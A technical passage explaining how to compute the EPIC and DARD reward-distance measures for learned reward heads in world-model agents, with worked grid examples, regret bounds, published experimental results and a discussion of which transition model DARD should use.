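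Some agents have this property for part of their training. When Dreamer 4 learns in imagination, Hafner and colleagues update only the policy and value heads and keep the transformer frozen, so one measurement of the pulled-back reward on a fixed set of transitions stays valid throughout that phase. They also report small gains from training the whole transformer at this stage, but doing so means repeating the measurement. Tharwat and colleagues likewise freeze the world model while their agent learns a series of tasks. Even with the world model and reward head frozen, a changing policy leads the agent to new states and new imagined latents, where the reward head may be less accurate.

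## Computing EPIC for a reward head

EPIC, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, can compare the pulled-back reward with the environment reward without a model of the dynamics, but it needs the values of both rewards on transitions that never happen.

### The canonical form

Choose a distribution over states, D_S, and one over actions, D_A. Let S and S' be two independent draws from D_S, and A a draw from D_A. Gleave and colleagues define the canonical form of a reward R as

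C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

The formula is easier to read with a shorthand. Let m(x) = E[R(x, A, S')] be the average reward for leaving state x with a random action and landing in a random state. Then

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γE[m(S)]

The terms γm(s') − m(s) are potential shaping with m as the potential, and the last term is a constant. Canonicalising a reward therefore does not change its policy ordering.

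If a reward contains shaping with potential Φ, its value on (s, a, s') includes −Φ(s) and γΦ(s'). Subtracting m(s), which also includes −Φ(s), cancels the first. Adding γm(s'), which includes −γΦ(s'), cancels the second. The last term removes constant offsets. Adding c to every reward changes the four terms by c, γc, −c and −γc, which sum to zero.

The full proof is short. Let R' be R plus γΦ(s') − Φ(s). Its average reward for leaving x is m'(x) = m(x) + γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(x). Substituting this into the canonical form gives

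C(R') − C(R) = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ(γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s')) − (γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s)) − γ(γE[Φ(S')] − E[Φ(S)])

= γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S')]

S and S' have the same distribution, so the difference is zero.

In the two-room environment, with uniform D_S and D_A and γ = 0.9, the environment reward (0, 1, 0, 1) has m = 0.5 in both rooms, and its canonical form is (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). The shaped head (0, 10, −10, 0) has m(A) = 5 and m(B) = −5. Its canonical value for A→B is 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 = 0.5, which matches the environment reward's, as do the other three values. The distance between the two rewards is therefore 0.38 before canonicalization and 0 after it, assuming the head includes the same shaping on impossible transitions.

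### The Pearson step and the estimator

The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards over transitions from the coverage distribution, so it is zero for any two rewards that differ only by scaling and shaping.

With many states, the averages have to come from samples. Gleave and colleagues draw N_V transitions from the coverage distribution and N_M pairs (x, u) of a state and an action from D_S and D_A. For each of the N_V transitions they compute

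R(s, a, s') + (γ/N_M) Σ R(s', u, x) − (1/N_M) Σ R(s, u, x),

where both sums run over the N_M pairs and x serves as the next state. They leave out the constant term, which cannot affect a correlation and would take another N_M² evaluations. The last step is the Pearson distance between the two lists of N_V numbers.

"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" sets N_V and N_M to 32,768, which requires about a billion reward queries. In a task where a point moves along a line, 25 comparisons with 30 random seeds took 6,738 seconds on a desktop processor, and the 95% confidence intervals were at most 0.006 wide. With batches of 4,096 and three seeds, the same comparisons took 17 seconds, and the widest interval was 0.023. The smaller batches are enough for a first look at a reward head.

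All transitions should use the same batch of pairs (x, u). Shaping then adds γ times the batch average of Φ, minus Φ(x), to every estimated m. The −Φ(x) parts cancel as in the proof, leaving the same constant for every transition, so shaping cancels exactly even in a small batch. Drawing fresh pairs for each transition would turn that constant into noise. Both rewards should also share the batch, so that they have the same sampling error where they agree.

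### What the head has to evaluate

For every sampled transition from s to s', the estimator requires the head's reward for moving from each of these two states to thousands of unrelated states. The meaning of such a query depends on the head's inputs.

The simplest case is a reward that depends on only one state. If R depends only on the next state s', m is the same everywhere, and the canonical form is R minus its mean. If R depends only on the current state s, m(s) = R(s), and the canonical form is γ(R(s') − E[R(S)]). These two forms are the same up to scale. When the environment reward and the head each depend on only one state, EPIC is the Pearson distance between two functions of the next state, and computing it requires no unrelated pairs. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* scores single images against a text description of a goal. It uses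 EPIC only for goal-based tasks, where it calls the distance particularly easy to compute. For tasks with no reward function, a human labelled individual states as goal or non-goal, and those labels replaced the true reward.

A MuZero-type head doesn't take the next state as input, so its m(x) is its average output over actions at x. The environment's m(x) also averages over random next states, so the two can differ even if the head is perfect.

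In a 10 × 10 grid with four moves, entering one goal cell near the middle gives a reward of 1, and moving into a wall leaves the agent in place. For the environment reward, m is 0.01 everywhere, because one random next state in a hundred is the goal. A perfect head has m = 0.25 in the four cells next to the goal, where one action in four leads there, and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9 and equal weight on all 400 state-action pairs, the correlation between the canonical rewards is 0.77, so the head has an EPIC distance of 0.34 even though it makes no error on any possible transition.

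A partial remedy is to replace the environment reward with its expected value for each state and action. Both rewards then have the same form, and the perfect head has a distance of 0. But the comparison now depends on the dynamics, and it loses exact invariance to shaping, for a reason given at the end of this section.

**Recurrent latents.** In a Dreamer-type agent, the previous latent and action determine each latent's memory, so if x and x' are moments from different recordings, no action leads from the latent at x to the latent at x'. Most pairs of states just never occur under the dynamics, but the network's equations make this pair impossible.

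One way to answer the query anyway is to give the head the recorded latent of x' and ignore x. The head is then a function of the state reached, so its m is constant and canonicalisation only subtracts the mean of its outputs. This leaves in place any shaping that the head has learned through its memory. Suppose the two-room environment gives the shaped rewards (0, 10, −10, 0) and a head predicts them perfectly from its memory. The environment reward canonicalises to (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), but the head's outputs stay at (0, 10, −10, 0), so the head's distance from the environment reward is 0.38 despite its perfect predictions.

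The better way is to run the agent's own update from the memory at x, using the action u and the observation from x', and record the head's output. The result depends on both states, as the canonical form requires. In Dreamer 4, this means appending an unrelated video frame to the context. The architecture can produce the resulting latent, but such a jump between observations never occurs in training, so the head hasn't learned what to predict after one. This method also takes more compute, since every query includes an encoder and memory step. Reducing N_M is the obvious way to use less.

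### The environment reward needs its code

EPIC also needs the environment reward's values for the same unrelated pairs. A log of rewards contains only transitions that happened, so EPIC requires the reward function itself, as code that accepts any s, a and s'. This code is often available in simulators, but is less likely to be available for recorded human play or a physical robot.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) simulates how missing rewards affect canonicalization. The simulation used eight states, one action and γ = 0.5, and every reward was 1 plus shaping from a random potential of size up to 20. The canonical value of a given transition should be the same whatever the potential, and it was when all rewards were known. When about a third were missing, its standard deviation over 1,000 simulations was 2.84, and with 77% missing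 it was 7.36, compared with an unshaped reward of 1. The shaping terms no longer cancel because the estimator sums over only the known rewards but still divides by the full batch size.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also tried fitting a regression model to the known rewards and using its predictions for the missing ones. This is close to circular for checking a reward head, because the regression is itself a learned reward with the same gap in its training data.

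Even with the code, the reward values can be strange. Many locomotion tasks reward velocity, (p' − p)/Δ, where p is the robot's position and Δ is the length of a time step. Between two unrelated states, this can be hundreds of metres per second. The canonical form is (1 − γ)(p' − E[p])/Δ, a reward for position, which is legitimate because the two rewards differ by shaping. But suppose a head predicts velocity perfectly on real steps and outputs a typical velocity for every unrelated pair, because it was never trained on such jumps. Its m is constant, so its canonical form is still velocity. Unless velocity and position correlate in the data, the distance is about 0.71, the value for uncorrelated rewards.

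### The objection about impossible transitions

These examples all illustrate an objection to EPIC that the DARD paper raised and Nyanhongo and colleagues restate. EPIC averages over every combination of state, action and next state, including physically impossible ones, where a learned reward is arbitrary. A 10 × 10 grid with four moves has 40,000 combinations. An agent that can only step to a neighbouring cell can produce fewer than 400 of them, so at least 99% of the combinations EPIC averages over are impossible.

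A single wrong reward value does little harm. Gleave and colleagues prove that if the reward of one transition (x, u, x') changes by λ > 0, the shaping that canonicalisation applies changes by at most λ(1 + γD_S(x))D_A(u)D_S(x'). With uniform distributions on the grid, this bound is about 0.0025λ. Systematic errors are the problem, and a network's errors on inputs unlike its training data are usually systematic.

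Gleave and colleagues deliberately made the canonical form independent of the dynamics. They argue that a reward function should describe the task, and the same task can arise under many dynamics. Transitions that are impossible in the training environment may also become possible in one with different dynamics or starting states, where a reward that is wrong on those transitions will cause trouble.

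The reply is convincing for a reward that will move between environments. If a wall disappears, some steps that were impossible become ordinary, and it is useful to know the reward for them. The reply is weaker for a reward head. Most independently drawn pairs are teleports across the environment, which no plausible change of dynamics would make possible. The head also depends on an encoder and a memory that were trained on one environment's dynamics, so new dynamics would disturb its inputs as well. Gleave and colleagues advise against including impossible transitions like teleports in the coverage distribution, but the averages inside the canonical form still include them. For an agent that stays in its training environment, a large EPIC distance may therefore come entirely from outputs that the agent never uses. The next section, on DARD, covers the experiments that test how much this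 matters in practice.

### The regret bound

The main theoretical argument for EPIC is that a small distance limits regret. Let π_R be an optimal policy for the environment reward R and π_R̂ one for the head. Gleave and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.9, for finitely many states and actions, that

J(π_R) − J(π_R̂) ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ · D_EPIC / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖₂ is the root mean square of R over the coverage distribution. K is a constant such that, at every time step, neither policy produces any transition with more than K times its probability under that distribution.

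The proof scales both canonical rewards to a root mean square of 1. Their mean absolute difference over the coverage distribution is then at most 2D_EPIC. Under either policy, the expected difference at each step is at most K times larger, so summing over time bounds the difference between that policy's returns under the two rewards by 2K · D_EPIC/(1 − γ). Regret compares two policies, so its bound is twice as large, 4K · D_EPIC/(1 − γ). Undoing the scaling multiplies this bound by the canonical reward's original root mean square, which is at most 4‖R‖₂, so the constant in the final bound is 4 × 4 = 16.

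For uniform coverage of all combinations, K is at most |S|²|A|. With 100 states and 4 actions, that limit is 40,000, so the factor 16K is 640,000. Suppose the reward is 1 for entering one goal state. Then ‖R‖₂ = 0.1, and the bound is 64,000 · D_EPIC/(1 − γ). No policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), since the reward per step is at most 1, so the bound is informative only if the distance is below 1/64,000, or about 0.000016. This requires a correlation above 0.9999999995. The average confidence interval in the large-batch runs of Gleave and colleagues was 0.0023 wide, about 150 times that distance.

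Better coverage helps. The step that bounds the canonical reward by 4‖R‖₂ requires a coverage distribution that draws s, a and s' independently, in the same way as the canonical form. Skalse and colleagues point out that some of EPIC's theoretical results fail when the distributions differ, as they do when coverage comes from real trajectories. Stopping the proof before that step avoids the problem, and centring the canonical rewards is harmless because a constant offset does not affect regret. For any coverage distribution with a finite K, this gives

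J(π_R) − J(π_R̂) ≤ 4Kσ · D_EPIC / (1 − γ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the canonical environment reward over the coverage distribution. In the grid with equal weight on the 400 possible transitions, K is at most 400 and σ is about 0.1, so the bound becomes informative below a distance of about 0.006. That is 400 times less strict than before, but still a correlation above 0.9999. A head with a distance of 0.05 would count as very good by most standards, and the theorem would guarantee nothing about it.

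For continuous states, Gleave and colleagues replace K with a term for how far the policies' transitions lie from the coverage distribution, and they assume that the reward changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. A sparse reward that jumps from 0 to 1 violates this assumption. Their limit result remains useful in practice. Under suitable coverage assumptions, they prove that regret goes to zero as the EPIC distance does.

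### Small distances with high regret, and the reverse

Skalse and colleagues extend the bound from optimal policies to any pair of policies. If π₂'s return under the head is at least as high as π₁'s, then switching from π₁ to π₂ lowers the environment return by at most a constant times ‖R‖₂ · D_EPIC.

They then object to the factor ‖R‖₂ because it can be very large even when the best and worst policies earn nearly the same return, and a loss in return should be judged relative to the gap between those policies. They prove that, in any environment, no constant U bounds the regret by U times the range of achievable returns times the EPIC distance.

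A slot machine shows why. Each pull leads to one of two states with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The environment reward is 100 in one state and −100 in the other, plus 0.01 if the agent pulls with its left hand. The head predicts the ±100 correctly but adds the 0.01 for the right hand instead. The two rewards correlate almost perfectly, and with equal weight on all transitions the EPIC distance is 0.00005. Yet a policy trained on the head always uses the right hand and misses the 0.01, the only reward the agent can influence. Every transition here is possible, so this failure is separate from the earlier objection. Dynamics-independence is a partial defence of EPIC, because the head would be right about the ±100, which would matter most in an environment where the agent could influence which state it reached.

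EPIC also fails in the other direction, because it can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies the same way under every transition function. Skalse and colleagues construct an example in which only one action in one state, s₁, has nonzero reward. The first reward is 1 if the agent stays in s₁ and a small amount ε if it moves to s₂, and the second swaps these values. Under any transition function, taking that action more often increases the return for both rewards, unless it leads to neither state, in which case all policies have the same return. With two states, two actions, uniform distributions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the EPIC distance is 0.70.

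Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret. They argue that no reward distance can give one in arbitrary environments, because in an environment that ignores the agent's actions, all policies are equally good and regret is always zero. That is a fair point about such an environment, but it does not cover the pair just described, whose difference does not matter in any environment. A large EPIC distance therefore does not prove that a reward head has a harmful error, and a small one is reassuring only if the agent's choices account for a good part of the reward's variance.

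### The leftover shaping term

The invariance proof ended with γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S')], which is zero because S and S' have the same distribution. In practice, people often take S from the states that transitions leave and S' from the states they reach. Over an episode of T steps, S then comes from s₀ to s_{T−1} and S' from s₁ to s_T, so the expression equals γ(Φ(s₀) − Φ(s_T))/T. With γ = 0.9 and a potential that rises from 0 to 10 over the episode, this is −0.9 for ten-step episodes and −0.009 for thousand-step ones.

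This leftover term is the same for every transition, so it doesn't change the Pearson distance. But it matters if someone compares the canonical rewards directly, or pools transitions from several datasets after canonicalising each with its own averages. Drawing S and S' from the same pool of states removes it.

Terminal states cause a more serious error. If m is set to 0 for them because no reward follows the end of an episode, shaping no longer cancels on the final transition, since m should include γE[Φ(S')] there as it does for any other state. With Φ = 0 at terminal states, each final transition comes out too low by γ²E[Φ(S')] relative to the others. For γ = 0.9 and an average potential of 10, the error is 8.1. It affects one transition in ten in ten-step episodes and only one in a thousand in thousand-step episodes, but the final transition is often the one that carries the reward.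 Evaluating both rewards on transitions out of terminal states, as for any other state, fixes the error, although a reward head isn't trained on those transitions either.

The leftover also varies between transitions whenever the distribution of next states inside m depends on the state. Let g(x) be the average potential of the next states used for m(x). Repeating the proof gives a leftover of

γ(γg(s') − g(s)),

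apart from a constant. If g is the same for all states, this is constant too. It is not constant when rewards are missing from a log, since each state then has a different set of known next states. Nor is it for a MuZero-type head, whose shaping can only reflect the next states that each action really leads to. A recurrent head has the same problem if its potential depends on memory, because the memory after a jump still depends on where the jump began. In all these cases EPIC removes part of the shaping and counts the rest as disagreement. The leftover is itself potential shaping, with potential γg, so it has no effect on which policies are better.

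## Computing DARD, which stays near possible transitions

DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, has the same two steps as EPIC, but it averages over next states from a transition model instead of over unrelated states. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*) designed it to evaluate a learned reward on inputs close to its training data.

### The transformation

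For a transition (s, a, s'), let S' be a next state that the transition model gives for s and a random action A, and let S'' be one that it gives for s' and a random action. (The capital S' is a random draw, while s' is the recorded next state.) The transformed reward is

C_T(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

The first two averages do the same job as in EPIC, but they cover only states that can follow s' or s. The last term is a constant in EPIC. In DARD it varies between transitions, because it has to remove the leftover shaping from the end of the previous section. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to R changes the four terms by these amounts:

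- R(s, a, s') changes by γΦ(s') − Φ(s)
- γR(s', A, S'') changes by γ²E[Φ(S'')] − γΦ(s')
- −R(s, A, S') changes by −γE[Φ(S')] + Φ(s)
- −γR(S', A, S'') changes by −γ²E[Φ(S'')] + γE[Φ(S')]

The first three add up to the leftover, γ²E[Φ(S'')] − γE[Φ(S')], and the fourth cancels it. Shaping therefore cancels even if the model predicts the wrong next states. Model errors can still affect the distance between rewards that are not equivalent, as the next section explains. The DARD distance is the Pearson distance between the two transformed rewards over the coverage distribution.

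The last term still includes impossible transitions, because S'' follows s' and not S'. Suppose the agent moves one cell to the right in the middle of the 10 × 10 grid. S' and S'' then each have four possible values, giving 16 combinations. Four of these are transitions that the grid allows, five link neighbouring cells but with the wrong action, and seven link cells three steps apart. None of them jumps across the whole grid, as many of EPIC's transitions do.

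### The estimator and its cost

For each of N_V transitions from the coverage distribution, the estimator uses N_A actions in s and the same number in s', and draws N_T next states from the model for each action. The last term pairs every next state of s with every next state of s', so the total computation is of order N_V N_A² N_T².

Wulfe and colleagues used 100,000 transitions and deterministic models, so N_T was 1. With 64 actions in one environment, the last term took about 410 million reward queries, and with 16 in the other, it took about 26 million. EPIC needs about a billion with its large batches. DARD also needs the model to predict 2N_A next states per transition, or 12.8 million predictions for 64 actions, and with a slow simulator these can take longer than the reward queries. Wulfe and colleagues took the actions from an evenly spaced grid instead of the recorded data, because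 a policy in training may try any action.

Reusing the same next states in all terms makes shaping cancel exactly, even in a small sample. It also allows a faster estimator, which pairs each next state of s with one randomly chosen next state of s'. Each state still appears equally often, so shaping still cancels exactly. The pairing reduces the computation to order N_V N_A N_T but adds sampling noise.

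Nyanhongo and colleagues estimate DARD from logged rewards without a simulator, by looking up which next states the log contains for s and s'. This works in a small grid, where the agent visits each cell many times. In a log of images or continuous states, almost every state occurs only once, so the only known next state of s is s'. R(s, a, s') then cancels against R(s, A, S'), and the other two terms cancel each other. The transformed reward is zero everywhere, so the distance is undefined. Computing DARD from such a log therefore also requires a simulator or a learned model.

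### The terms for a latent head

Applying DARD to a pulled-back reward means encoding the model's next states and passing them to the head. How much work this takes depends on the head's inputs.

**Heads that score only the latent reached.** If the reward depends only on the next state, R(s', A, S'') and R(S', A, S'') have the same average and cancel. The transformed reward is

r(s') − E[r(S')],

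the reward for the state reached minus the average reward over the states that random actions in s would reach. This takes only N_A N_T model predictions per transition and no impossible ones. Unlike EPIC, DARD doesn't reduce to a plain Pearson distance for such rewards, because it subtracts a different average in each state.

**MuZero-type heads.** Let m(x) be the head's average output over actions in state x. The transformed reward is

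R̂(φ(s), a) + γm(s') − m(s) − γE[m(S')].

The head doesn't take S'' as an input, and we only query it on real states with available actions. The environment reward does take S'', and the two rewards can disagree in terms that use it. In the 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 for entering the goal, the perfect MuZero-type head had an EPIC distance of 0.34. Its DARD distance, with the same weights and γ = 0.9, is 0.16. All of this distance comes from the last term, since the two rewards are equal on every possible transition.

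Replacing the environment reward with its expected value for each state and action reduces the distance to 0, as it does for EPIC. But shaping then no longer cancels exactly. In a deterministic environment, the remaining term is γ²(g(s') − E[g(S')]), where g(x) is the average potential of the states that follow x. This term is small if g changes little between neighbouring states.

For recurrent heads, DARD uses the agent's own memory update, as EPIC does, but the updates from s and s' use observations that can follow those states, so they are ordinary steps for the network. The last term updates the memory at S' with an observation that follows s' rather than S', which is a small jump, so shaping that depends on memory still doesn't cancel completely.

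### The experiments with known dynamics

Wulfe and colleagues compared EPIC and DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, the agent steers towards a goal among moving balls. When it gets close, it receives a reward, and the agent and the goal move to new random positions. In Reacher, a robot arm receives a reward when its tip reaches a target, and penalties for the tip's distance from the target and for large actions. The transition model for Bouncing Balls assumed that every ball keeps its velocity, while the one for Reacher was the simulator itself.

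The comparison used six rewards. The first two were the environment reward and a version of it with shaping based on the distance to the goal. The third, the feasibility control, gave the shaped reward on feasible transitions and random noise on all others. The other three were neural networks. One learned the shaped reward by regression on ordinary transitions. Another did the same on shuffled transitions, which combined each state with the action and next state of a random other transition, as EPIC does. The last learned from preferences between pairs of trajectories, with labels based on their true returns.

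Coverage came from either a policy that acted at random or an expert policy. Wulfe and colleagues also trained a new policy on each reward and measured its return under the environment reward. They repeated the whole process, including data collection, with five random seeds. Each pair of distances in the table lists random coverage first and expert coverage second.

| Environment | Reward | DARD | EPIC | Return of trained policy |
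|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Shaped | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 12.0 |
| | Feasibility control | 0 / 0 | 0.642 / 0.601 | 12.2 |
| | Regression, shuffled | 0.012 / 0.010 | 0.014 / 0.006 | 11.9 |
| | Regression | 0.028 / 0.013 | 0.690 / 0.613 | 12.0 |
| | Preferences | 0.110 / 0.060 | 0.697 / 0.650 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Shaped | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 78.4 |
| | Feasibility control | 0 / 0 | 0.529 / 0.221 | 83.4 |
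| | Regression, shuffled | 0.031 / 0.130 | 0.027 / 0.061 | 80.4 |
| | Regression | 0.050 / 0.184 | 0.182 / 0.175 | 82.3 |
| | Preferences | 0.064 / 0.251 | 0.165 / 0.170 | 32.8 |

Policies trained on the environment reward itself had returns of 9.6 in Bouncing Balls and 82.4 in Reacher.

The feasibility control matches the shaped reward on every feasible transition, so it isolates the effect of impossible ones. Its EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls is 0.642, the same as the Pearson distance without canonicalisation, probably because the noise averages out to about zero, so EPIC subtracts almost nothing and leaves the shaping in. DARD's distance of exactly 0 makes it look slightly better than it is. Its last term also uses impossible transitions, and noise on those would have raised the distance, so the control must have treated these near-possible transitions as feasible.

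The regression model shows the same problem in a trained network. In Bouncing Balls, its EPIC distance is 0.690, close to the value for unrelated rewards, although policies trained on it did as well as those trained on the shaped reward. Its DARD distance is 0.028. Training the same type of network on the same target, but with shuffled transitions, reduced the EPIC distance to 0.014, which is strong evidence that impossible transitions caused the large distance. Shuffling is rarely an option for a reward head, because it requires the true reward for transitions that never happened.

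The effect in Bouncing Balls is large partly because Wulfe and colleagues gave the network squared distances between s and s' as inputs, knowing that these become extreme on impossible transitions. In Reacher, the network received the plain state, action and next state, and the regression model's EPIC distance under random coverage was 0.182, still more than three times its DARD distance.

Reacher also has the only clear case of a harmful learned reward. Policies trained on the preference model had a return of 32.8, against 82.3 for the regression model, yet the preference model is slightly closer to the environment reward under EPIC (0.165 against 0.182). That difference is only about one and a half standard errors across seeds and could be chance, so EPIC fails to separate the two models. DARD ranks them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference model and 0.050 for the regression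 model. This difference is reliable, at nearly five standard errors, but its size indicates little about how much return is lost.

These results don't support a fixed threshold for a good DARD distance. In Reacher, a distance of 0.064 came with a loss of more than half the return, while in Bouncing Balls a distance of 0.110 came with a better return than the environment reward produced. Distances also depend on coverage: the good regression model in Reacher has a distance of 0.184 under expert coverage, nearly three times that of the bad preference model under random coverage. Within each environment and coverage distribution, though, DARD always ranks the preference model worst of the three networks.

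The return is also an imperfect reference. In Bouncing Balls, policies trained on the environment reward did worse than those trained on any other reward, probably because shaping makes the task easier to learn.

Wulfe and colleagues also generated 128 rewards for Reacher by drawing random weights for the distance penalty, the action penalty and the goal reward. Rewards with small DARD distances generally produced policies with high returns. This depended largely on whether the goal reward was positive or negative, which is an easy difference to detect. Some rewards with small distances still produced poor policies, apparently because they were so sparse that training had not finished.

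Across 100 random samples of the same size, EPIC and DARD varied about equally for noisy copies of the environment reward. DARD varied less for the ordinary regression model, and EPIC varied less for the one trained on shuffled transitions. In Bouncing Balls, small samples from the random policy often contained no reward, which left the distances undefined.

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DARD as more predictive and accurate than EPIC. Results from other tests are more mixed. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments and found that the correlation between distance and regret was 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. Their comparison also counted impossible transitions in the final distance, which removes much of DARD's intended advantage.

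Nyanhongo and colleagues found that DARD was generally better than EPIC at identifying shaped copies of a reward when the log was incomplete. They also used the distances to identify which agent had produced a set of trajectories, using rewards that were either assigned to the agent's behaviour or inferred from it. Over 28 combinations of environment and reward type, DARD was more accurate in 12 and EPIC in 16. The case for DARD is therefore strongest when a network's outputs on impossible transitions are unreliable and a good transition model is available, as is usual for a reward head in a simulator.

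### Short time steps

DARD failed in Point Maze, an environment in which a point moves through a maze to a goal. Under random coverage, a regression model had a raw Pearson distance of only 0.007 from the environment reward and an EPIC distance of 0.015, but a DARD distance of 0.195. Under expert coverage, its DARD distance was 0.480.

Wulfe and colleagues attribute this to the short time step. The agent barely moves in one step, whichever action it takes, so all the next states have nearly the same reward. DARD subtracts the average over these next states, which removes most of the reward's variation and leaves the head's errors. When they made the time step five times longer, the DARD distance under random coverage fell to 0.016. They had made a similar change to Reacher before their main experiments.

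Suppose the environment reward has a standard deviation of 1 over the whole dataset but only δ = 0.05 between the states that different actions lead to, and the head has an independent error with standard deviation ε = 0.02 on each transition. The correlation of the raw rewards is 1/√(1 + ε²), so their Pearson distance is 0.01. After DARD's subtraction, the correlation is about δ/√(δ² + ε²), so the distance is 0.19. For small errors, the distance is roughly ε/(2δ), so halving the time step, which about halves δ, about doubles the distance. An error that changes smoothly between neighbouring states increases the distance less, because the subtraction removes most of that error too.

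EPIC had favourable conditions in Point Maze. The environment reward didn't depend on the next state, so the network learned to ignore the next state, and impossible ones did little harm. The network had also learned an unshaped reward, which left little shaping to remove. EPIC's small distance may still have made the network look better than it was. Policies trained on the network had a return of −8.0, compared with −4.7 for policies trained on the environment reward. Wulfe and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the published returns for learned rewards in this environment, so policy training may explain part of the gap.

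For agents that act at high frequency, DARD has a second problem besides noise. It can miss a serious error if the last action before a reward makes no difference. Suppose an agent plays a throwing game with two buttons. The left button throws a ball at a target, and the right one throws it wide. The ball is then in the air for one step, during which the buttons do nothing. After it lands, the left button rings a bell and the right does nothing, and one step later a new round begins. The environment reward is 1 for a hit and 0.1 for the bell, but the reward head outputs −1 for a hit and 0.1 for the bell.

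Both rewards depend only on the state reached, so the transformed reward is r(s') − E[r(S')]. While the ball is on its way to the target, every action leads to a hit, so the transformed value is 1 − 1 = 0 for the environment reward and −1 − (−1) = 0 for the head. Only the bell gives a nonzero transformed reward, and the two rewards agree there, so the DARD distance over possible transitions is 0. A policy trained on this head still throws wide in every round and gets a reward of only 0.1. The EPIC distance, with equal weight on all possible transitions, is above 0.99.

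This situation is common at short time steps. Dreamer 4 takes 20 actions per second in Minecraft, so a single action will often not decide whether an item arrives. A DARD distance near 0 could then mean only that the head agrees with the environment about the few rewards that depend on the last action.

One remedy is to hold each action for k steps and treat the block as a single transition, whose reward is the discounted sum of the rewards in the block and whose discount is γᵏ. For rewards that depend only on the states reached, the transformed reward is this sum minus its average over all actions that could have been held. In the throwing game with γ = 0.9, setting k = 2 puts the throw and the landing in the same block and raises the DARD distance from 0 to 0.98. The block has to be long enough for actions to affect the reward within it, so it makes sense to report the distance for several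 values of k.

### Objections to the transformation

Skalse and colleagues criticise DARD's construction on several grounds. Their first objection is that its last term can depend on transitions that the environment never produces. They try to show why this matters with three states in a cycle, where every action leads to the next state. Two rewards are both 0 on all possible transitions. On impossible ones, the first reward is 1 for one action and the second is 1 for the other. Every policy has a return of 0 under both rewards, but Skalse and colleagues conclude that the DARD distance between them is positive.

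That conclusion depends on the coverage distribution. For a possible transition in the cycle, S' is always s' and S'' is always the state after it, so all four terms are 0 for both rewards. The transformed rewards are therefore constant over possible transitions, and their correlation is undefined. The distance can be positive only if the coverage distribution includes impossible transitions. Skalse and colleagues include them by drawing S and S' independently in their definition of DARD. Wulfe and colleagues allow any coverage distribution and used recorded transitions in their experiments, so the example does not apply to DARD as they used it.

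The objection still holds, because the perfect MuZero-type head in the 10 × 10 grid is a counterexample that uses only possible transitions. It ranks all policies exactly as the environment reward does, but its DARD distance from that reward is 0.16. This problem doesn't arise in the cycle, because each state there has only one successor.

A second criticism is that the transformed reward need not be a shaped version of the original. A shaping term is a function of s' plus a function of s, but DARD's last term depends on both together. Skalse and colleagues therefore find it unclear whether the transformation preserves the policy ordering, or whether two rewards with the same transformed reward must be equivalent. The throwing game is a counterexample to both, since its transformed reward omits the hit entirely and is the same for two rewards that assign the hit different values. Applying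 the transformation twice can also give a different result from applying it once.

They also object that DARD has no regret bound. In the throwing game, if the coverage includes only possible transitions, the DARD distance is 0 but the regret is most of the available return, so no bound proportional to the distance can hold. Adding impossible transitions to the coverage would reveal the error, because a jump to a hit from any other state has a transformed value near 1 for the environment reward and near −1 for the head. But it would also make the cycle example valid and bring back the unreliable outputs that DARD was meant to avoid.

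*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) removes shaping with a canonical form that uses only possible transitions and always differs from the original reward by shaping alone. This form is the unique shaped version of the reward with the smallest sum of squares. With sampled data, one could approximate it by fitting a potential Φ that minimises the average of (R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s))² over the recorded transitions. This needs no transition model, but it requires a separate fit for each reward, and any error in the fitted potential leaves some shaping in the result.

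## Choosing the transition model that DARD needs

DARD needs next states that a recording doesn't contain, and the transition model supplies them. The model's errors affect both transformed rewards and can make a reward head look better or worse than it is.

### Three sources of next states

The most direct source of transitions is the environment's simulator. One loads the state s, runs one step for each action, and encodes the resulting observations for the head. The environment reward takes the simulated states directly, so the encoder and the head are the only learned parts in the comparison.

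The main drawback is the number of simulator steps, which reached 3.2 million for Reacher in the experiments of Wulfe and colleagues. For an agent that works from images, each step also requires rendering and encoding an image. The simulator must also be able to restore a complete state, including quantities that the images don't show, so these states have to be saved during data collection, along with the agent's memory if it is recurrent.

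Without a simulator, one can train a separate network on recorded transitions to predict the next real state. The reward code can score these predictions, and the encoder can convert them into latent states for the reward head. The network shares no weights or training loss with the agent, so its errors are less likely to coincide with the head's. This works best when the state is a short list of numbers. If the states are images, the network has to be a video model, and the reward has to be computed from generated frames.

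Such a network also needs enough input to determine the next state. Wang, Cai and Hong (2026), in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, tested this on a rotating point with only one visible coordinate. After 16 steps, a predictor given only the current coordinate had a squared error of 0.778, and one given the last eight values had an error of 0.056. A single image is also insufficient input when the next state depends on velocity.

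Using an existing world model avoids training a new one, but a model that is accurate enough for one purpose may not be for another. Tharwat and colleagues used a world model that had never been trained on their target tasks. Policies that imitated its rollouts did far worse than policies that imitated real demonstrations of the same tasks, but the model still helped a robot retain old skills. For DARD, the model must be accurate on the states and actions that the estimator will query.

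The third option is the agent's own latent dynamics model. It is already trained, runs quickly and outputs latents that the reward head can take as input. But the environment reward can be computed only after these latents are decoded, and decoding adds errors.

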